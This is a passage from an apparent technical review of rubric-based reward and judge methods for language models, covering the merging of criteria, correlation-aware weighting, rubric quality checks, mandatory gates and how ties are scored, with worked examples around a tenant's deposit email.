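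That may be right, but the prompt also removes criteria that aren't paraphrases. The joined list can contain up to 35 criteria, so the cap of 20 can force the model to drop as many as 15 even if none are duplicates. The instruction to delete contradictory criteria removes still more. It describes them as "perspective-specific artifacts", which is an odd reason to delete them in a method designed to collect different perspectives.

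A shorter list also produces more ties, because fewer combinations of points are possible. RewardBench 2 counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as an error, so accuracy can fall just because the list is shorter. The 7B model's below-chance 43.7% on JudgeBench suggests that ties were common there too. Paraphrases may even help reduce ties, because a judge model makes mistakes and two wordings of one requirement give it two chances to notice a difference between the answers.

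Poor merging by weak models is a less likely explanation. Fu and colleagues don't name the model that did the merging. If each model merged its own lists, the smallest model should have had the largest drops, but GPT-OSS did. The cap would explain that pattern if stronger models write longer lists.

A fairer test would merge paraphrases and change nothing else. *PReMISE* (2026) uses a prompt closer to this. It first groups similar criteria into clusters, then has a model propose which criteria within each cluster to merge. Every criterion must appear exactly once in the output, merged or unmerged, so none should disappear unnoticed. The prompt also includes the advice "When in doubt, keep rubrics separate", where "rubric" means a single criterion.

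Before merging criteria, a developer could measure how repetitive the list is. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares every pair of criteria by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and averages the values that reach 0.8. If no pair does, the result is zero. This average can't show how much repetition there is, since one repeated pair and fifty can give the same value. The number of pairs that reach 0.8 would be more useful.

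Independent evidence supports both pooling and some distrust of automatic merging. *Rubricon* had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics per task from the same general prompt, without roles, and pooled them without removing duplicates. The pool's ranking of eight models' answers had an average rank correlation of 0.402 with the ranking from expert-written rubrics, compared with 0.364 for the draft that the paper's selection step chose as best. But the pool had 103 criteria on average, compared with 21 for the single draft.

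They also tried having language models flag duplicates, but this didn't consistently improve the rubrics. Deleting everything that any call flagged removed distinct criteria, while deleting only what all the calls flagged left duplicates in place. Adding specific missing criteria and removing misleading ones did help, raising the correlation to 0.428 with only 32 criteria. The long, repetitive pool outperformed the short draft, but the edited list outperformed both and needed less than a third of the pool's judge calls.

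### Why correlated criteria add little

Shen and colleagues follow the opposite principle to MRRG's, prompting the generator to write rubrics that don't punish the same error several times. Their RRD method also uses a model to reject any new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning.

They justify this with a bound on how often a rubric will prefer the worse of two answers. Each criterion casts a vote for one of the answers. On average, the vote of criterion k leans towards the better answer by an amount μₖ, its edge over guessing. The rest of the vote is noise, which comes from ambiguous wording, mistakes by the judge model or peculiarities of the question. The rubric picks the wrong answer when the combined noise outweighs the combined edge, and the probability of this satisfies

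P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the list of weights and μ is the list of edges, so w·μ is the total weighted edge. Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Its diagonal contains the noise variance of each criterion, and its other entries measure how much each pair of criteria tends to err together, so wᵀΣw is the variance of the total weighted noise. The limit on the error rate falls as the fraction grows.

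Suppose that there are m criteria with equal weights, that each has edge μ and noise variance σ², and that every pair has noise correlation r. The total edge is mμ. The variance of the total noise has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, which add up to σ²(m + m(m − 1)r). Dividing the squared edge by this variance gives

(μ² / σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor on the right is the effective number of independent criteria.

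| Noise correlation r | 5 criteria | 15 criteria | 25 criteria | 35 criteria | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.25 | 7.35 | 7.95 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.88 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.33 |

If the correlation between criteria is 0.3, going from 5 criteria to 25 adds the equivalent of less than one independent criterion. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 with 25 criteria more than doubles the effective number of independent criteria. If this model is right, roles help to the extent that they lower the correlation, and asking the same evaluator for a longer list soon stops helping.

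The bound is too loose to predict accuracy, but it is more useful for comparing designs. For example, if each of 25 criteria favours the better answer 72% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.3, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below about 70%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The bound also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer more than half the time. A criterion that favours neither answer only adds noise and dilutes the others.

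A paraphrase adds almost no new information but doubles the weight of its concern. This hurts if all concerns are equally informative, but helps if the repeated concern predicts people's preferences much better than the rest. The disagreement over repetition therefore depends on whether concerns that several roles raise predict preferences better than concerns that only one role raises. A developer could test this with labelled preference pairs, but neither group reports having done so.

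### How correlated real criteria are

Kohli applied the same formula to the panel of nine judge models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges already gave an effective number of 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

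Scores for different qualities should be less correlated than scores from judges answering the same question, but the measurements vary widely. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), pairwise correlations between five criteria across 210 attempts ranged from 0.45, for data integrity and presentation, to 0.74, for data integrity and correct execution. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found much less overlap when two models scored summaries for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The average agreement between criteria was 0.10 for one model and 0.06 for the other, on a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means agreement by chance.

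Neither set of figures measures r directly. Good consulting reports tend to be good in several ways at once, which raises the correlation between scores even if the noise is independent. The agreement measure for the summaries can instead be too low, because it falls when one criterion receives higher marks than another on average, even if the two rise and fall together.

In MRRG, r also depends on the judge model, because a single model checks every criterion. If that model is more lenient towards fluent answers, its errors will be correlated across criteria, even though using different roles can make the criteria more varied. Fu and colleagues don't report correlations between criteria from different roles, so it is unclear how much their roles lower r.

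### Weights that allow for correlation

If a developer knew the edges, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. But estimating the edges requires labelled preference pairs, which methods like RRD and MRRG are meant to avoid. Shen and colleagues therefore use "whitened" weights:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

where 1 stands for a list of ones. Whitening transforms the criteria's scores into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance, and the formula gives those quantities equal weight. Shen and colleagues show that, under certain symmetry assumptions, this is the safest choice when nobody knows which criteria have the largest edge.

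Suppose a rubric has three criteria. Two paraphrase each other and have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is unrelated to them. Equal weights give the paraphrased concern 67% of the total weight. Whitening changes the weights to 0.745, 0.745 and 1, which reduces that share to 60%. If all three criteria have equal edges, the fraction in the error bound rises from 1.96 to 2.07 in units of μ²/σ², and the best possible weights would give 2.11.

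Whitening thus removes only part of the double counting, which makes it a compromise between the two positions on repetition. If four roles write nearly identical criteria that are unrelated to the rest of the list, their combined weight after whitening is twice (the square root of four) that of a single unrelated criterion. It would be about four times that of the single criterion under MRRG's rule, and equal to it after a full merge.

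Shen and colleagues compared three ways of weighting criteria from RRD.

| Judge model and benchmark | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

In all four rows, whitening beats model-assigned weights, which beat equal weights, although the differences are small. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's 0.9-point gain from whitening over model-assigned weights amounts to three of the 350 pairs. The evidence from PPE is stronger, because a 1.1-point gain there is about 110 of the 10,200 pairs used. Model-assigned weights are still better than equal weights, so a model's ratings of importance have some value.

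Whitening seems to help more when RRD runs longer. RRD normally stops after a model has rejected 15 proposed criteria. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% with model-assigned weights. With whitened weights it barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%. They attribute the difference to correlated criteria that accumulate in the later rounds. This is relevant to MRRG, which uses long lists of criteria with model-assigned weights, but nobody has yet reported testing whitening on its rubrics.

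The formula would be difficult to apply to MRRG because MRRG writes new criteria for every question, so a developer would have to estimate the correlations between criteria from many answers to the same question. A list of 25 criteria has 300 pairwise correlations, and RRD's eight sample answers per question would be far too few to estimate them reliably. The formula also fails on the resulting matrix without some adjustment.

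Unlabelled scores also mix noise with real differences in quality, so whitening can reduce the weight of two criteria that agree because both correctly detect the better answer. Broad criteria are especially likely to lose weight this way. If a criterion has a correlation of 0.5 with each of three others that are unrelated to one another, its whitened weight is zero. If the correlation is slightly higher, the weight becomes negative, and an answer loses points for meeting the criterion.

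Weighting the criteria can't add independent information. In Kohli's experiments, established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria by how well they separate the systems under evaluation. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each test item is and how sharply it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. A criterion that about half of the systems meet tends to receive a high weight, and one that all of them meet receives none. On one set of financial tasks, selecting criteria this way reduced the number needed to reach a target ranking accuracy from 131 to 49.

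This approach assumes that criteria are independent once a system's overall ability is known, so it doesn't correct for criteria that paraphrase each other. It can also undervalue safeguards. If no current model cites an invented law in the tenant's email, the criterion against doing so gets no weight, and the rubric won't penalise a later model that does.

### Criteria that conflict

Weights matter most when criteria favour different answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. One answer offers two travel options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria. If the criteria about options and cost have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights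 reverses the result, and nothing in the rubric determines which weights are right.

Judge models often settle such conflicts without reporting them. Pan and colleagues told six open-weight models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to withhold a verdict. With reasoning switched off, the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped. That answer always met more criteria than the other, although the prompt had banned majority voting.

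With reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But even a model that reasons well can follow the rule only if the rubric states it. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh conflicting criteria, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice.

When criteria conflict, MRRG resolves the trade-off through its score formula rather than leaving it to the judge model. The trade-off is visible in the weights, but nobody chose it deliberately, and it depends on how many roles happened to raise each side.

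Suppose, for example, that one answer to the tenant's request is just the email, and another is the same email followed by three sentences of advice: deposit rules differ between states, proof from the move-in date matters, and there are steps to take if the landlord refuses. The longer answer breaks the user's two-sentence limit (weight 1), and the shorter one fails three criteria from the expert and the educator (weight 2 each). Both meet the other 12 criteria, which are worth 32 points in total.

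Keeping all the criteria, as MRRG does, gives the longer answer 38/39 (0.97) and the shorter one 33/39 (0.85), so the longer answer wins clearly because of advice the tenant didn't ask for. Still, keeping apparently conflicting criteria is sometimes sensible, because a better answer may satisfy them all. Here, such an answer could give the three pieces of advice in two sentences.

If a merging model treated the limit and the advice as contradictory and deleted all four criteria, both answers would score 32/32, and the rubric could no longer reward brevity or useful advice. RRD's filter is less destructive because it checks each new criterion against the existing ones and rejects only the new one if it is the opposite of an earlier one. The filter's prompt also defines opposites narrowly. For example, limits of 120 and 150 words don't count, since an answer can meet both.

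A developer could instead make a criterion conditional, such as "If the user asked only for an email, does the response limit other advice to two sentences?" MRRG's judge prompt includes the question, so the judge model can check the condition. Conditions about the question are fairly safe because they apply equally to every answer, but conditions about the answer can reward omissions. For example, one criterion in a *Rubricon* rubric for a severe peanut allergy requires any answer that discusses epinephrine, the emergency treatment, to say that it is injected into the outer thigh. An answer that never mentions epinephrine could pass this criterion.

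The remaining option is to report a separate score for each role.

| Role | Email alone | Email with advice |
|---|---|---|
| User | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Domain expert | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Educator | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| AI researcher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linguist | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores show who would object to each answer and why. When evaluating models, a developer can pass cases where the roles disagree to a person or state a priority, such as following the user's role when the request is for a finished document. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for every answer, so the developer has to choose the trade-off in advance, for example by type of task. *CalibratedRubric* multiplies the weight of actionable advice by five in decision-support tasks and the weight of creativity by three in creative tasks.

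Withholding a verdict when criteria conflict is practical if conflicts are fairly rare. Pan and colleagues examined about 30,000 comparisons in which people had judged two AI systems on four broad criteria and then chosen an overall winner. Naming a winner only when no criterion favoured the other system settled 78% of the comparisons, and the result contradicted the person's overall preference in 0.9% of cases where there was one. Requiring each criterion's weight to be between 20% and 40% settled another 2.5%, but 3.9% of those verdicts were wrong. With 25 narrow criteria, most pairs of answers would probably conflict somewhere, so the rule would work better with five role scores.

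Even a well-chosen trade-off between criteria depends on whose ratings it uses. In another dataset, four people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each person's own ratings, it contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of the other three people instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. A judge model that checks the user's criteria also substitutes its ratings for the user's, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

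## Checking the rubric before it is used

MRRG pools the criteria and sends them straight to the judge model, without requiring anyone to review them. A faulty criterion then affects the score of every answer to that prompt, so it is worth checking for faults first. Researchers usually assess rubrics by how well the resulting scores agree with human judgments, but poor agreement may come from the rubric or the judge. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI examine the rubric on its own, using methods from educational testing.

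### Asking a panel which criteria are essential

Their main measure is the content validity ratio (CVR), which dates from 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of them call it essential, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if every panellist calls the criterion essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If four of five do, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6.

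A ratio of 0.6 from such a small panel is weak evidence, because five panellists tossing coins would reach it 19% of the time. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024), which used seven human experts to check test questions, set a minimum of 0.71. Reaching that minimum takes six of the seven votes, which coin tosses would produce only 6% of the time. A panel of five would need a unanimous vote to meet a similarly strict standard.

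Aich and colleagues use a simulated panel. GPT-5.5 reads the task instruction, but not the rubric, and writes one-line profiles of five relevant experts. It then votes as each of them. For a review of how ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks, the panel consisted of an emergency medical director, a paramedic who does quality reviews, a cardiologist, a protocol compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Fu and colleagues decided against choosing roles for each task in this way when writing criteria.

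For the tenant's email, the panel might include a housing lawyer, a tenants' adviser, a letting agent, a mediator and a specialist in business letters. All five would probably call "ask for the full $900" essential. But perhaps only the lawyer and the mediator would call "avoid wording that could read as an admission of damage" essential, which would give it a ratio of −0.2. Deleting every criterion with a negative ratio would then remove this one, which a single evaluator could easily have missed. The ratio favours consensus, whereas MRRG uses several roles to collect concerns that most of them would not raise. It is therefore safer to have a person read the low-ratio criteria than to delete them.

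### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A low ratio doesn't show what is wrong with a criterion, so Aich and colleagues also compiled a list of faults. Experts wrote critiques of existing rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into categories, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds covering 85 rubrics. The examples in the table are for the tenant's email.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
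|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The criterion uses a vague term and sets no standard for it | "Is the email suitably professional?" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a source or an expected answer | "Is everything about deposit law correct?" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements | "Is the email polite, complete and brief?" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the request calls for | Nothing checks whether the email asks for the money |
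| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the request | "Does the email give the landlord exactly 14 days?" |
| Redundant | Two criteria test the same thing | Two criteria check the sum of money |
| Hackable | An answer can pass through a superficial feature | "Does the email use the word 'evidence' three times?" |
| Misaligned | The criterion tests something the user doesn't want | "Does the email offer to pay for cleaning?" |
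| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can make up for a core failure | Politeness has weight 3 and asking for the money has weight 1 |

MRRG's templates forbid vague and compound criteria, so those faults should be less common in its rubrics. The rubrics almost certainly contain redundant criteria, because MRRG deletes only exact duplicates. They are also likely to contain rigid criteria, because each role reads a sample answer first.

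### The corruption experiment

To test whether their measures can identify these faults, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 good rubrics written by human experts, half for professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and half for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They introduced eight of the faults, one at a time, into half of each rubric's criteria, which produced 480 damaged rubrics. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with a quarter and three quarters of the criteria damaged, which brought the total to 720. A Claude Sonnet model rewrote the criteria, and GPT-5.5 assessed the results. The ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, leaves the text unchanged, so they tested it separately.

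They took 17 measurements of every rubric, including the average CVR, the number of criteria, the share of criteria that concern the core of the task, and how well the criteria match objectives that simulated experts proposed. A simple classifier then identified the fault from the changes in these measurements in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model at the time, identified the fault directly from the rubrics in 56.7% of cases. It called far too many rubrics misaligned, recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones and missed every case of ungrounded verification.

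The comparison is unfair to Opus because the classifier received the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Opus saw only one rubric and also had to consider that it might be undamaged. A developer with a newly pooled rubric has no clean original either. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing such a rubric would require norms from a large population of rubrics, which they don't provide.

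The lack of an original rubric for comparison matters most for missing criteria, the fault that MRRG is supposed to prevent. The panel is much worse at noticing missing criteria than bad ones. Deleting half the criteria significantly changed five measurements, but four were counts of criteria, which are informative only if one knows the original number. The fifth measured how closely the distribution of points matched the importance of the task's objectives, and the standardised effect on it was only 0.38, compared with an effect of 2.83 on the average CVR when criteria were made hackable.

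A fault in a rubric can also raise its average score. Merging pairs of criteria into compound ones raised their average relevance, because each merged criterion addressed more of the task. Choosing rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to favour those with a few broad criteria, which are harder to judge consistently.

### How pooling dilutes a core requirement

Aich and colleagues also compared the weights in the original rubrics with the panel's votes. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same CVR, so there was no ranking to compare. In 10 of the other 48, criteria with more weight tended to have fewer votes. The panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts, although the paper's abstract attributes the votes to "an expert panel". The result shows that people and a model disagreed about importance, but not which was right.

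Even a rubric that ranks its criteria sensibly can penalise a core failure too lightly. An answer that fails one criterion of weight w and meets all the others keeps 1 − w/W of the full score, where W is the total weight. The following table gives this fraction for criteria of weight 3.

| Rubric | Total weight | Score left after one weight-3 failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator, NASDAQ request | 19 | 84% |
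| Average human-written rubric in ResearcherBench | about 26 | 88% |
| Five roles, tenant's email | 39 | 92% |
| Illustrative pool of 25 criteria with an average weight of 2.2 | 55 | 95% |

The ResearcherBench row uses figures from *Autorubric*, which reports that the benchmark's rubrics average 14.3 criteria and that only 14% of these criteria have weight 3. Long human-written rubrics therefore dilute core requirements too. In the 60 rubrics that Aich and colleagues studied, an answer could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and still keep 95.0% of the score on average.

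Rankings depend on the gaps between answers, and an answer that fails a weight-3 criterion loses three points however long the rubric is, so a high remaining percentage isn't a problem in itself. But a rubric with more points makes those three easier to recover. An answer that meets the core requirement still loses to one that doesn't if it scores more than three points lower on the other criteria. Those criteria are worth 16 points in the 19-point rubric and 52 in the 55-point one, so there are many more ways for this to happen in the longer rubric.

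Near-duplicate criteria partly counteract the dilution. If three roles state the same core requirement in different words, each with weight 3, an answer that fails it scores 46/55, which is again 84%. This is a better argument for keeping paraphrases than the claim that agreement signals importance. But duplication doesn't help with a core requirement that only the domain expert recognises.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests for dilution in a way that developers could copy. It edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the edits changed a weighted-sum rubric score. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. That drop was no larger than the noise, since paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning also moved the score by about 1 point.

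### Gates, caps and groups

The most direct remedy is a gate, which sets the score to zero if an answer fails any mandatory criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, multiplies the weighted score by 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and by 0 otherwise. With a gate on "ask for the full $900", an email to the landlord that never mentions the money would score 0 instead of 0.85 (33/39).

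Other versions limit what can trigger the gate. *CARE* (2026) applies it only to criteria written to prevent known ways of gaming the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* labels criteria as essential or additional and allows partial credit. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two.

The judge model's mistakes do much more harm when criteria are used as gates. The rubric for the tenant's email has nine criteria of weight 3. If all nine were gates and the judge wrongly failed each one 5% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless email would have a 37% chance of failing at least one. With only two gates, the chance would be about 10%. Because MRRG's roles give weight 3 to so many criteria, a developer shouldn't turn all of them into gates. A unanimous panel vote followed by a human check would be a better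 way to choose them. Criteria that a program can verify are even safer as gates, and in Bank-World programs check all 25 criteria about required actions.

Gates also give every failing answer the same score, so a nearly adequate answer ties with a useless one. A developer can avoid this by ranking answers by how many hard requirements they meet and using the remaining criteria only to break ties. If the reply date and the request for money were both hard requirements, an email that included only the request would then rank above one that included neither.

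A cap on the number of points each role can contribute stops a role that writes many criteria from dominating the score, but it can't make a core requirement decisive. Even if each of the five roles could write only one criterion of weight 3, the total would be 15, and an answer that failed one criterion would keep 80% of the score. Such a strict cap would also discard most of the criteria that the extra roles contributed.

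*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the symptoms and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, grouping reduced the points gained by naming an item from 7.3 to 2.2 and increased the points lost by deleting the key advice from 0.9 to 2.2. Changing the weights alone did not help when the researchers trained models on the rubrics.

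Groups are only a partial solution, since an answer can make up for failing one group by passing another. MRRG's roles would also make poor groups. The bare email to the landlord fails two of the educator's three criteria, both about extra advice, so it would also lose the educator's points for avoiding a misconception.

### Whether simulated experts share the generator's blind spots

All the measures that depend on a simulated panel share the weakness that a model may approve its own mistakes if it both writes the criteria and votes on them. For RubricBench's SQL-to-MongoDB request, a panel of simulated database experts might well vote unanimously for the model's completeness criterion. The panel couldn't vote for requiring the response to admit that the task is unrealistic, because that criterion appeared only in the human rubric.

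The corruption experiment largely avoided this situation, because people wrote the original rubrics, a Claude model damaged them and GPT-5.5 voted. To check whether the results depended on GPT-5.5, Aich and colleagues repeated the measurements for three faults with two other Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found similar drops in the average CVR. For hackable criteria, for example, the effect was 2.51 instead of 2.83.

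This is good evidence that different models recognise obviously bad criteria, but we can learn little from it about good criteria that all the models overlook. Kohli found correlated errors among judge models, which suggests that such shared gaps are common.

Using a different model for the panel should help somewhat. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment called GER-Eval, in which rubrics from the same model were consistent with one another but differed considerably from those of other models. A second model would therefore probably raise some different concerns, though not necessarily those that people have.

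A stronger test would compare the panel directly with people. A developer could delete one criterion from each of RubricBench's human-written rubrics, show the panel the rest and ask what is missing. If the panel rarely named the deleted criterion, its approval of a pooled rubric would be weak evidence that the rubric is complete. Aich and colleagues report no comparison between their simulated panel and human experts.

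People can also check a rubric without writing one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes about a patient visit, then wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed, so even experts with two examples in front of them often wrote rubrics that didn't reproduce their own judgement. MRRG's developers could apply the same check to a sample of pooled rubrics. This would take two human labels per prompt. It would catch rubrics that can't separate good answers from bad ones, but not a missing criterion on which the two trial answers are equally good.

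### Wording that predicts the verdict

A criterion that looks sensible to a panel can still fail to control the judge model's verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict whether a judge model would mark a HealthBench criterion as met. Its only input was the criterion's text, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which corrects for one verdict being more common than the other, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

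Much of this may be harmless. Some criteria are harder to meet, and HealthBench includes criteria that describe harmful statements, which most answers don't make. A classifier can learn these patterns even if the judge grades every answer on its content.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, more directly. They had another model write pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge was right about both answers in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs and wrong about both in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. Random guessing would be right about both 25% of the time, so the judge did only moderately better than chance.

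They also kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as intended in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. This test is less convincing because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics".

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was a small and fairly old model, and stronger ones would presumably do better. But Fu and colleagues also use it, among other models, to write criteria and check answers against them. Before using a rubric with a particular judge, a developer could write a passing and a failing answer for a few of the most important criteria and see whether the verdicts differ.

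Scoring a blank answer is another easy test. In the tenant's rubric, a blank answer would meet all four criteria that begin with "avoid", worth 12 points in total, and the limit on extra advice, worth 1, so it would score 13/39, or 33%. A gate on "contain a complete email" would fix this.

### How well generated criteria match expert ones

Generated rubrics can also be compared with rubrics that experts wrote for the same prompts, and the match is usually modest. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that ready-made models reproduced expert criteria poorly when given no examples. MRRG's roles also work without examples. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar prompts brought its wording closer to the experts'. However, the method did less well when a language model compared the meaning of the criteria, so similar wording does not reliably indicate similar content.

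Another approach is to compare how the two kinds of rubric rank answers. The edited rubrics from *Rubricon* came closest to the experts' rankings. Their correlation was 9% higher than that of the next-best method, RRD with whitened weights, but still only moderate, at 0.428.

Shah and colleagues found closer agreement in a narrower setting. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 model each wrote a rubric, and the rubrics were used to rank notes from seven versions of a medical documentation system. For the first four versions, the clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (median rank correlations of 0.47–0.57) than with the generated ones (0.34–0.44). For the last three, they agreed slightly more with the generated rubrics (0.42–0.46) than with each other (0.38–0.43). A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and a generated one about $0.02.

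Because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, the same rubrics scored all seven versions. Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to improvement in the generated rubrics, but those rubrics stayed the same while the notes changed. Most of the later notes scored near the maximum, which left little variation in scores on which the clinicians' rubrics could agree. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on repetition, which guaranteed some overlap.

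Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different aspects of care. For example, if none of the notes contains a dangerous dose, a rubric that checks doses and one that doesn't may produce the same ranking, and the difference will appear only when a later system makes that mistake.

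## Testing the rubric as a judge of paired responses

Fu and colleagues tested whether the pooled rubric gives the better answer a higher score, using answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE whose correct order is already known. This is a more direct test than comparing the generated criteria with expert ones.

### From yes/no calls to a verdict

The generator writes the pooled rubric once for each question. The judge model then makes one yes/no call per criterion for each answer, and the answer with the higher weighted score wins.

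Scoring with the rubric takes one judge call per criterion for each answer. With 15 to 35 criteria, a pair of answers needs 30 to 70 calls, and a RewardBench 2 question with four answers needs 60 to 140. A judge without a rubric needs one call per pair, or two to compare the answers in both orders.

In return, the order of the answers can't affect the result, because the judge evaluates each one separately. This is a substantial advantage for some models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models without question-specific rubrics on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs labelled by human experts. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. The difference was under 4 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in the MRRG experiments,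 so it had little bias to remove.

### The main results

Fu and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Each model wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. The researchers compared MRRG with three other methods: a single evaluator without a sample answer, a single evaluator with one, and Chasing the Tail, which repeatedly revises a rubric so that it separates good answers from slightly better ones.

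With GPT-OSS-120B, MRRG scored 74.5% on RewardBench 2, 74.8% on JudgeBench and 57.8% on PPE. It beat the best baseline for each model and benchmark by 3.1 to 16.4 points. Fu and colleagues highlight larger gains, measured from weaker baselines of 52.3% on RewardBench 2 and 56.5% on JudgeBench.

MRRG came first in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which is more convincing than any single gain. A 3-point gain on JudgeBench, for example, would be only about 11 of its 350 pairs, which could easily be luck. The 15 results aren't independent, since every model saw the same questions, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

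Each model both wrote the criteria and checked responses against them, so the results can't show whether better criteria or more accurate checking explains the larger models' higher scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu et al., 2026) separated the two for ordinary rubrics written from the prompt alone. On RewardBench 2 without its ties domain, Qwen3-8B scored 50.6% with its own rubrics and 57.0% with rubrics from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When DeepSeek did the judging as well, the score was 68.7%, so the better judge added almost twice as much as the better generator. If the same holds for MRRG, a developer with a limited budget should spend it on the judge, although the judge makes by far the most calls and is therefore more expensive to upgrade.

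### Why some scores are worse than guessing

Several baselines score below the 50% expected from choosing at random between two answers. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B used the criteria from just one role, it scored between 36.2% and 44.8% on JudgeBench, depending on the role. With 350 pairs, a score of 36% is about five standard errors below 50%, so chance can't explain it.

Scores this far below 50% are more likely to mean that many pairs tie, and that a tie counts as an error, than that these rubrics actively favour wrong answers. If the judge merely failed to spot the errors in JudgeBench's wrong answers, the scores should be near 50%. RewardBench 2 does count ties as errors, but for JudgeBench and PPE this rule is inferred from the scores. A rubric that is right about 60% of the pairs it separates, but ties on 30% of all pairs, scores 42%.

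Other researchers treat ties differently. Shen and colleagues define one answer as preferred only if its score is strictly higher. *GenRubric* (2026) counts a tie as wrong if the expert rubric ranks one answer above the other, and counts a ranking as wrong if the expert rubric ties them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives half a point for a tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) counts ties as errors in its main figure but also reports the tie rate and the accuracy on untied pairs. This is the most informative of these practices, because readers can work out the result under other rules.

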